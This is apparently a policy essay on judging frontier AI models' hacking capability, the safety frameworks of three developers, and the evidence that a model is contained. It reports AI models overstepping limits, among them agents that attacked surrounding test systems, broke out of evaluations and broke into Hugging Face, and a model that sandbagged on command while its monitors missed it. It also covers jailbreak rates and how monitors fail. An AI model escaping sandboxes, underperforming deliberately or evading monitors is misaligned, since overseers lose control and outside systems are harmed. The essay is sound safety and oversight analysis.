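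The name "time horizon" is also a little misleading, because it refers to how long a task takes a human, not the model. GPT-5.5 needed less than 11 minutes for a task that might take an expert 12 hours. A 12-hour horizon also applies only to neat problems similar to those in the test. Real intrusions are often messier, so the model can't necessarily do everything an expert does in 12 hours.

### How much a model helps people

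In all the tests described so far, the model works alone. To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators also need to know how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Researchers call this difference *uplift*.

To measure uplift, a researcher would recruit people with similar skills and randomly give half of them the model, while the other half had only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Both groups would attempt the same attack on a practice system with the same time limit. In a hypothetical trial, if two out of 20 novices succeeded with the search engine and nine out of 20 with the model, the uplift would be 35 percentage points. Professionals might mostly succeed either way, so measuring the time they saved would be more useful.

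Such studies are slow and expensive, and a newer model may be released before the results are published. The results also depend on how well the participants use the model. A novice who gives up after one refusal makes the model look less useful than it would be to a criminal who kept trying.

When OpenAI assesses risk, it considers uplift, which is whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack needs, for both well-funded and small groups. But OpenAI designed its expert-led tests to exclude human help. It notes that in most work of this kind, a human researcher suggests ideas and steers the agent away from dead ends. A skilled attacker working with Astra might therefore achieve more than Astra did alone.

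Tests without human help are more informative about what novices could do with a model. If a model can carry out a whole attack from a one-sentence instruction, someone with no skill who has unrestricted access to it can do almost everything the model can. These tests become a better guide to novice use as models become more autonomous, but they still don't measure what an expert could add.

### Skill, speed, cost and copies

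Governments are concerned about the scale at which Astra can work, which is roughly its skill multiplied by its speed, affordability and the number of copies running. A single human hacker with the same skills would not worry them much, since several countries employ many such people.

Recent results suggest that all of these are changing. GPT-5.5 solved its 12-hour task about 70 times faster than the estimate for a human expert. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. OpenAI let Astra split its work on the browser among up to 64 copies of itself, whereas an organisation that wants 64 more human experts has to hire them.

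Cheap repetition can turn a mediocre success rate into a high one. Imagine a model that succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts on a certain target. It fails 70 per cent of the time, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 3 per cent. The chance of at least one success in ten is therefore:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, or 97 per cent.

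An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, so a policymaker who is reassured by a 30 per cent success rate may be making a serious mistake.

The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of how the others went, which is often false. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the challenges at the first attempt. If its attempts had been independent and the challenges equally difficult, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four attempts, but it solved 68.7 per cent. Sol probably found some programs easy and others nearly impossible, so more attempts at the hard ones helped little. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so ten copies are much less varied than ten people.

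The assumption can also fail because defenders who notice the first failed attempt may block the attacker or fix the weakness before the second. This protects a particular target, but does less to stop a criminal who doesn't mind which company pays the ransom, because someone who attacks a thousand companies and gets into 3 per cent of them has 30 victims.

### The tools around the model

A model on its own only produces text. To hack anything, it needs surrounding software that runs its commands, returns the results and keeps notes when the work gets too long for the model to remember. Developers call this software a *scaffold* or *harness*. A score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together, within a particular budget.

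AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold and a small token budget when it measures time horizons. This makes models from different years comparable but understates what the newest ones can do. With the small budget, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks but fell short on the sixth. Without the limit, the same model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how fast the field appears to be advancing.

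In OpenAI's browser test, Astra could use the company's programming software, debugging tools, the web and up to 64 helpers. ExploitGym allows much less. OpenAI ran the version that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing extra software, partly to prevent cheating and partly to make a sandbox escape less likely. These are good reasons, but an attacker would not work under the same restrictions, so a safer test may give a lower score.

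Scores also depend on how the answers are marked. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version specialised for security work, scored lower than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. The company believes this was because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that it was worse at finding flaws. To compare two scores, a reader therefore needs to know the tools, token budget, number of attempts and marking scheme, and whether the safeguards were on.

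### From test networks to defended ones

Zero Energy was hardened, which made it more difficult to break into, but it was not defended, because nobody was there to respond to alerts. The test therefore does not show whether a real company's security team would stop the attack. The team might notice the intruder in the first hour and disconnect the machines it was using, or it might not read the alert until the next morning, long after a five-hour attack had ended.

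One small sign that defenders still have an advantage is that Astra scored about the same as Sol on *evasion*, the skill of avoiding security measures, although it was far better at most other things. Astra averaged 52 per cent and Sol 51 on the evasion challenges in Irregular's set of 22 narrower challenges. This is thin evidence because there are so few challenges, but evasion is the skill that matters most in a monitored network. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Results from those ranges would be more useful to policymakers than another perfect score on an unmonitored network.

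Sceptics reasonably point out that high test scores don't necessarily lead to harm. The research organisation Epoch AI mentions their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards that the tests leave out, and attackers may take months to make full use of a new tool. The July break-in at Hugging Face also showed that models can get into a real company's systems, although one case isn't enough to estimate how often they would succeed.

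Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. This advice seems right, because stronger defences are useful even if the tests exaggerate the danger.

It is much harder to estimate from a score how many hospitals or banks will suffer an attack, because that also depends on who can get the model, how they would first get into a network, how quickly the victims install updates and whether anyone is watching. The same model could be a grave danger to a water company that rarely updates its software but a manageable one to a bank that monitors its network day and night. The classified benchmark planned in the United States may cover some of these factors, though outsiders will not be able to check it.

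## How much capability calls for stronger safeguards?

Leading companies mostly use *capability thresholds* to decide what protection a model's test results call for. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, chooses tests for it, and promises to have certain safeguards in place once a model has it. For example, a company might promise that if a model can break into a bank's network without help, the company will encrypt the model's weights and screen customers' requests before selling access.

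Safeguards take time to build, so developers need to know early that a model will require them. Anthropic's first safety policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin between the models it tested and the point of danger. In October 2024 the company conceded that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI sets no fixed margin. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

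Some capability thresholds include a specific test score. On one virology test, OpenAI uses 31 per cent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 56 per cent. OpenAI's system card gives no such score for its top level of cyber capability, so the company judges whether a model has reached that level by considering all the results together.

### The thresholds of three companies

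OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. A model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many important, well-protected systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

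At the High capability level, OpenAI must secure the model during development, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against the model's misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. It must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

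Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. Its models' score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in three months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes GPT-5.4, released in March, as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were also High, and GPT-6 Astra became the first Critical model in September.

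Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats cyber capability as a misuse problem, alongside weapons and harmful manipulation. It covers misaligned models separately, with levels that concern stealth, a model's awareness of its situation, and AI research. OpenAI instead lists a model's ability to get past its sandboxes and monitoring among the dangers of High cyber capability. OpenAI's approach seems better after July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face without a malicious user.

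Each part of Google's framework covers both security and deployment. The company reserves its most rigorous governance for "critical capability levels" but applies some safeguards before a model reaches them (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, Google tightened the framework by adding "tracked capability levels", which should catch less extreme risks sooner. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes this change and a higher security standard but finds the new section on governance thin. Google still decides whether a model has reached a level, with little accountability to outsiders.

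The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but not for cyber capability. A model could therefore find thousands of zero-days, as Mythos Preview did, without crossing a threshold for that ability. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless calls cyber capability the biggest driver of change in the company's latest risk assessment, affecting its sections on misalignment, monitoring and the security of the model weights.

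Under this policy, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, which must explain why it thinks the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. The threshold for misaligned systems covers internal use because Anthropic expects danger from these systems to appear first inside AI companies. Anthropic makes the decisions, but since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the reports and must approve the reviewers.

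Anthropic has also loosened its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced much of this with public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause, but this is much weaker than a promise to do so. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

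Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April even though it had no cyber threshold. Without one, outsiders could not know in advance what level of hacking skill would lead the company to withhold a model, or whether it would do the same next time.

### GPT-6 Astra, from test result to release

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a rare public example of a model going through the whole process. On 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House, and says this could be the first time a leading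 developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but smaller runs continued. If the monitoring system raised its most serious kind of alert, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

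Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether its new controls count as the missing standard for Critical models, which the framework lets OpenAI decide. In 2025, the company also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August.

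On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Its main evidence was the exploits that Astra had developed for a hardened browser and operating system. This evidence does not fit the threshold perfectly, because the definition requires exploits of every severity in "many" hardened systems. Irregular had found that Astra could also break into phones and cloud databases, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI sensibly chose the more cautious reading, but another company could have used the same vague wording to conclude that its model was not Critical.

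OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It considered three disasters in particular: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. It also considered harm Astra might do without a malicious user.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still succeeded against the model alone, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and on restricting or banning accounts. OpenAI's testers found new jailbreaks, and the company added defences against them. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

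OpenAI tested for misbehaviour by giving the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' agents, but it could not automatically pause them on every interface and warned that harm might occur before the monitor intervened.

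The product OpenAI approved was also much less useful for hacking than the model it had tested. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92 per cent for vetted defenders.

After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. Its public account of the safeguards reasonably omits details that might help attackers, but it also gives no estimate of the remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, had argued that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance and so do not commit OpenAI to much. The Astra decision supports this criticism, since outsiders can examine much of the evidence but can't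 tell how strong it had to be.

### Absolute risk and added risk

When judging a model, a developer can count all the harm it might do or only the harm it adds to what other available models make possible. If criminals can already download an equally good hacking model, refusing to sell them another protects few people.

Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and promises to follow the recommendations only in some cases where it is confident that competitors are too. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears has not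 yet arisen.

OpenAI allows itself a narrower exception. It may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could let its own fall below the other's. But if a third company without such a rule released a model with weaker safeguards, both could relax theirs.

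Added risk is a reasonable measure for misuse, but it has a serious weakness. If ten developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, each can truthfully call its contribution small, even though together they add ten points. Any comparison with models already available also has to use a model of similar ability. Free access to Kimi K3 might weaken the case for restricting models that are no better at writing exploits, but it does little to justify selling the far more capable Astra without safeguards.

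The argument from added risk mostly fails for loss of control. If a company's agent breaks out of a test and damages a hospital's computers, the harm to the hospital is no smaller because another company's agent could have done the same. OpenAI's exception nevertheless covers safeguards across a capability area, whether they protect against misuse or misbehaviour by the model. It would be better to limit the exception to safeguards against misuse.

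The August delay is also some evidence that a company can slow down alone without giving up too much. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI slowed down anyway and still released Astra within a month. A year-long delay would be a much harder test of Anthropic's argument.

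### Capability and expected harm

Some of the disagreement is about whether a threshold should measure capability or expected harm. A capability threshold applies when a model can do something dangerous, whereas an expected-harm threshold would apply when the likely damage, after allowing for safeguards and defences, becomes too great.

Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to use a model for attacks. If 1 per cent get past its safeguards, 5 per cent of those attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million, the expected harm is:

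10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × $2 million = $10 million a year.

If someone publishes a jailbreak and 20 per cent of attempts now get through, the expected harm rises to $200 million, even though the model is no more capable. A capability threshold would not reflect this change. It would also treat a model that only a few trusted engineers can use the same as one available to everybody.

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, least of all for the most serious disasters. OpenAI designed its Preparedness Framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and there is no record of AI-enabled attacks on that scale to calculate a rate from. A developer who wants to release a model could choose slightly more optimistic figures at each step and arrive at a much lower total.

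In practice companies use both kinds of measure. OpenAI uses capability to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, then considers the remaining risk when deciding whether to release it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence and a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Assessing capability first seems right, since a company can test it long before it has data on harm. But the release decision needs a published limit on acceptable risk, even a rough one, or critics have no standard to hold the company to.

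### When tests can no longer rule a capability out

Once models pass nearly every test, a developer who wants to rule out danger has to find harder tests or rely on judgment. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but acknowledged that the possibility was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting to find that the model had crossed the threshold.

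OpenAI went further with Astra by tightening its controls as soon as it could not rule out Critical capability. To see why this makes sense, suppose extra precautions cost $100 million and releasing a Critical model without them would cause $5 billion of expected harm. The precautions are worth their cost if the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 2 per cent. These figures are invented, but when the possible harm is so much larger than the cost of the precautions, waiting for proof of danger is a mistake.

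Models may also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a test and hide it, OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to notice. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this unprompted. There was no sign that Astra had done so in its capability tests, but the possibility makes a low score less reassuring, though a high score is still good evidence of ability.

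The precautionary approach sometimes blocks defenders' legitimate work. It could also make thresholds meaningless, because if developers can never rule out danger, every new model will need the strongest protection. That level of protection may be right for the most capable models, but the developer would then need further thresholds for still stronger ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework has nothing above Critical, so a successor to Astra could be far better at hacking without triggering any new requirement. This is a good reason to rewrite the framework, provided OpenAI adds higher levels rather than relaxing the existing ones.

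### Who should judge

All three companies judge their own models. They know the models best, have access to everything and can act quickly. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical even though doing so was somewhat against its own interests, which shows that self-assessment is not always a formality. Irregular, the AISI and the outside jailbreak testers helped by supplying evidence, but OpenAI decided how much was enough.

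A company can also reorganise the staff who make these judgements. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Either way, no outside body had to approve the arrangement.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion came too late, because the company's launch partners had Mythos Preview well before the public announcement on 7 April. The complaint depends largely on whether early access for partners counts as a release. The issue is small compared with the danger of the model itself, but Anthropic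 wrote the rule, interprets it and decides whether it has broken it.

Anthropic itself thinks the best long-term arrangement is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. The developer would still run most of the tests but could no longer approve its own argument, the step where its commercial interest is most likely to affect the result.

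## What evidence would show that a model is contained?

Government guidance and security research suggest seven things to check when judging a developer's argument that its model is contained: whether the model is cut off from the internet and other systems, whether its weights are safe from theft, whether its misuse safeguards hold up against experts, whether the developer monitors tests as well as products, how quickly staff can detect and stop a problem, how the model has behaved, and whether someone independent has checked all of this.

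Much of the guidance is only weeks old. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents it was testing in July acted against real people. On 1 October, the institute announced that it could resume most of its evaluations after tightening its controls on internet access, starting to monitor evaluations in real time, and reassessing the design of the tests and their environments.

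On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for anyone who runs such tests. It covers tests in which a model can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, and tests in which its safeguards are weakened or off. It doesn't cover agents in ordinary business use, which come under the directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped to write.

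### Isolation from the internet and other systems

The best evidence of isolation is the absence of any network connection. An assessor can inspect a test computer to confirm that it has no network cable or wireless hardware, and the conclusion hardly depends on how capable the model is. But most tests need some connections, for example to the servers that run the model. The assessor then needs a list of every permitted route and what can pass along it.

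Evidence that a model is contained has to show how the sandbox actually works, not just what its designers intended. OpenAI describes tests in which outside testers told its models that they had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had given them access. In one test, a model broke into a real website because its address happened to match the name of the fictional target. Staff could provide better evidence by trying to reach outside systems from inside the sandbox before every run and confirming that they can't. Security specialists who know the design should also try to break out.

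The Australian Signals Directorate recommends working out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends granting few permissions and using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. These precautions limit what a model can do after an escape, but they don't make an escape less likely. The agency cautions against relying only on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards. An assessor should not count a prompt instruction such as "stay inside the test network" as a barrier.

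Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some in the industry are considering connected tests, which would reverse a generation of practice. An isolated test may not show what a model can do in the real world. AISI gave its agents internet access for this reason, since a human attacker would have it too. It now expects its testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. This seems right because AISI's agents needed the internet partly to download tools, which testers can often copy into the sandbox beforehand.

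### Security of the weights

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | None specified |
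| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

To show that a model meets one of RAND's security levels, a developer would need a record of every copy of the weights and of everyone who can use them. A single forgotten copy on a poorly protected server can make the other protections irrelevant. The developer would also need results from staged attempts to steal the weights. From level 3, RAND calls for an elite outside team to attack the system with access to its design and code, and to test what a disloyal employee could do. At level 4, RAND adds repeated attempts to extract the weights, some automated and some manual.

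Level 4 also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a strict limit makes theft very slow. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 10 kilobytes a second, enough for a good deal of text. A thief who used the whole connection would need:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 200,000,000 seconds, or more than six years.

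RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. Some thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would severely disrupt it without being effective. The experts also disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. They mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, but their views on the highest levels varied widely. At one extreme, some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, and at the other, some thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers. A claim to have reached level 4 or 5 therefore needs much more explanation than a claim to have reached level 2, which has a fairly settled meaning.

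RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of its requirements, to give AI companies the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They propose a network with no outside connections that keeps the weights in even more isolated enclaves. Large transfers between enclaves would have to use encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

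The draft has no measures specific to a misaligned model that tries to steal its own weights, though many of the defences against spies would also help. Another update, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), applies a similar five-level scheme to research know-how. Someone can pass on part of that know-how in a short conversation, and a rival who learned enough of it could build a similar model without stealing any weights.

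OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be well short of level 5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two unnamed people put both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says the same report placed them below level 3. These are second-hand accounts of anonymous sources, so the exact level is uncertain. But if they are roughly right, neither company can show that its weights are safe from a capable government. A developer that claims its weights are secure should therefore specify which attackers they are secure against.

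### Safeguards against misuse

Demanding proof that no jailbreak exists would be unrealistic. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and that every model was vulnerable. The article dates from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and safeguards have improved since then, but OpenAI's testers found new jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra before its release.

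Useful evidence would be how much skilled work it takes to find a jailbreak, how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak works on, and how soon the developer can fix it. A refusal rate on a fixed list of requests is less informative, because attackers look for requests the model will answer. If a model refuses 99 per cent of the list, an attacker only has to find a request like those in the other 1 per cent and can then use it repeatedly.

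A report that outside experts found nothing serious can also mean very different things. Ten specialists who spent a month testing the model, knew how the classifiers worked and could try again after each failure would provide far more reassurance than two people who spent an afternoon typing requests into the public product. An assessor should ask for the testers' hours, skills and access along with their results.

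### Monitoring and response

Many developers built their monitoring to catch customers who misuse a product. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear earlier, during development, so monitoring has to include the company's own research, its internal agents and any tests it runs or commissions. The first piece of evidence is therefore the share of this activity that the monitoring covers. Even if a monitor catches 99 per cent of problems in the released product, that is no evidence about a test it doesn't cover.

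Developers can test how well monitoring works where it applies by staging harmless examples of forbidden behaviour and counting how many the monitor catches. They also need to count false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs involve a serious problem, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the normal runs. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms along with the 9 real ones. Over 99 per cent of alarms would be false, and tired staff might start dismissing them. Without the number of false alarms, the monitor's 90 per cent detection rate isn't good evidence that anyone would act in time.

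Speed of detection is a separate criterion because even a perfect monitor is of little use if staff read its report the next day. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the unsanctioned behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July, and that the alarm came on the morning of the 28th. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Detection was slow because AISI was relying on general security monitoring and had nothing built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its new monitoring should be able to flag or block actions outside a test's scope as they happen.

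Whether an hour is good enough depends on how much the model can do in an hour. A response time that would be excellent against a human intruder may be too slow for an agent that works many times faster. Developers should compare their response times with the speeds they measure in capability tests. They should also practise responding. The Australian guidance tells testers to try out emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems when needed. Unannounced drills, including some at night and at weekends, would be much better evidence than a written procedure.

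The total should include the time it takes to warn anyone affected. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that OpenAI's first disclosure of an incident affecting a government agency was inadequate in timing and method.

### The model's own conduct

An assessor should look at what a model tried to do as well as what it achieved. If a model looks for a way out of its sandbox in half of its runs and never escapes, the sandbox has worked, but the developer has learned that containment relies heavily on it. In OpenAI's temptation tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding systems, while GPT-6 Astra showed restraint. That result is encouraging for anyone who has to contain Astra.

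A model's good conduct is still weaker evidence of containment than a good barrier. AISI concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". A model's conduct can change with the task, and a developer can't observe it on every task in advance. In some of AISI's July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the problem. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, although some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

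This is why AISI changed its tests. It now checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, and it assumes that a capable model may try to go further. But a developer who wants to offer good conduct as evidence should deliberately include impossible tasks in separate, well-isolated experiments, because good behavior when work is going smoothly shows little about how a model behaves when it is stuck.

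### Who does the checking

For each of these criteria, an assessor also needs to know who gathered the evidence. Outsiders are less likely to overlook a problem that would delay a release, but the access they are given limits what they can find. A tester who can only send requests to the finished product can judge its refusals, but needs access to internal systems, records and staff to judge its monitoring or the security of its weights.

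Giving outsiders deeper access to sensitive systems adds risk, because each of them is another person whose password an attacker could steal. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix that matches types of access with their risks, based on work with 39 experts. A matrix like this could help settle disputes when a company refuses access on security grounds, because the two sides could discuss specific precautions.

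Even government testers depend on companies for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share its models. An assessor's report should therefore state what access the assessor asked for, what the company refused, who chose the tests and whether the company could edit the findings. Testers need checking too, and after its own incident AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review.

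### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs a model in a sandbox 3,000 times and it never escapes. This rules out a high escape rate, but the model could still escape often enough to matter a great deal once people use it at scale.

Let *p* be the chance of an escape in any one run, and assume that every run is independent and has the same chance. The probability of *n* clean runs in a row is:

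(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest escape rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is approximately:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 runs without an escape, the 95 per cent upper limit on the escape rate is 3/3,000, or one escape in 1,000 runs. At that rate, 100,000 later runs would lead to about 100 escapes. The 3 in the numerator comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

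The clean record alone can't rule out 100 escapes in the next 100,000 runs, and anyone deciding whether to allow those runs should know this. That doesn't mean 100 escapes are likely, and the true rate might be zero. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million clean runs. At $50 each, about the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy, those runs would cost $150 million.

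Small tests provide little evidence that a model is contained. In AISI's July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its task in one of 35 runs. If that is its true rate, there is about a 36 per cent chance that it would stay within its task in all of another 35 runs.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because runs are often not independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks, each repeated 100 times, and whether a model escapes depends almost entirely on the task. The developer then effectively has only 30 observations, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent of tasks, not 0.1 per cent of runs. A set of 3,000 varied tasks is therefore far better evidence than 3,000 runs of a few tasks. The tasks should also resemble the later use, because a clean record on short puzzles is weak evidence about agents that work for days.

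If a model escapes and the developer repairs the sandbox, the count of clean runs should usually restart from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different sandbox. Reporting "one escape in 3,000 runs, now fixed" would wrongly imply that the 2,999 clean runs had tested the repair.

These limits are the main reason to prefer physical isolation where possible. An engineer can confirm in a minute that a cable is absent, and that is better evidence that the model can't escape by that route than a thousand test runs without an escape.

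### When safeguards fail together

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations that use agents to apply overlapping layers of security. This is good advice, but the extra layers help less if they fail in the same cases.

Suppose a developer has three safeguards against misuse: the model's training to refuse, a classifier that screens requests, and a monitor that reviews accounts. Each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that all three miss is:

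0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Suppose a model has three safeguards, each of which misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, 10 out of 10,000 attacks would get past all three. But if the same attacks fool all three, the second and third safeguards add nothing, and 1,000 would get through. An assessor who knows only that each safeguard misses 10 per cent can't tell how many attacks would get past all of them.

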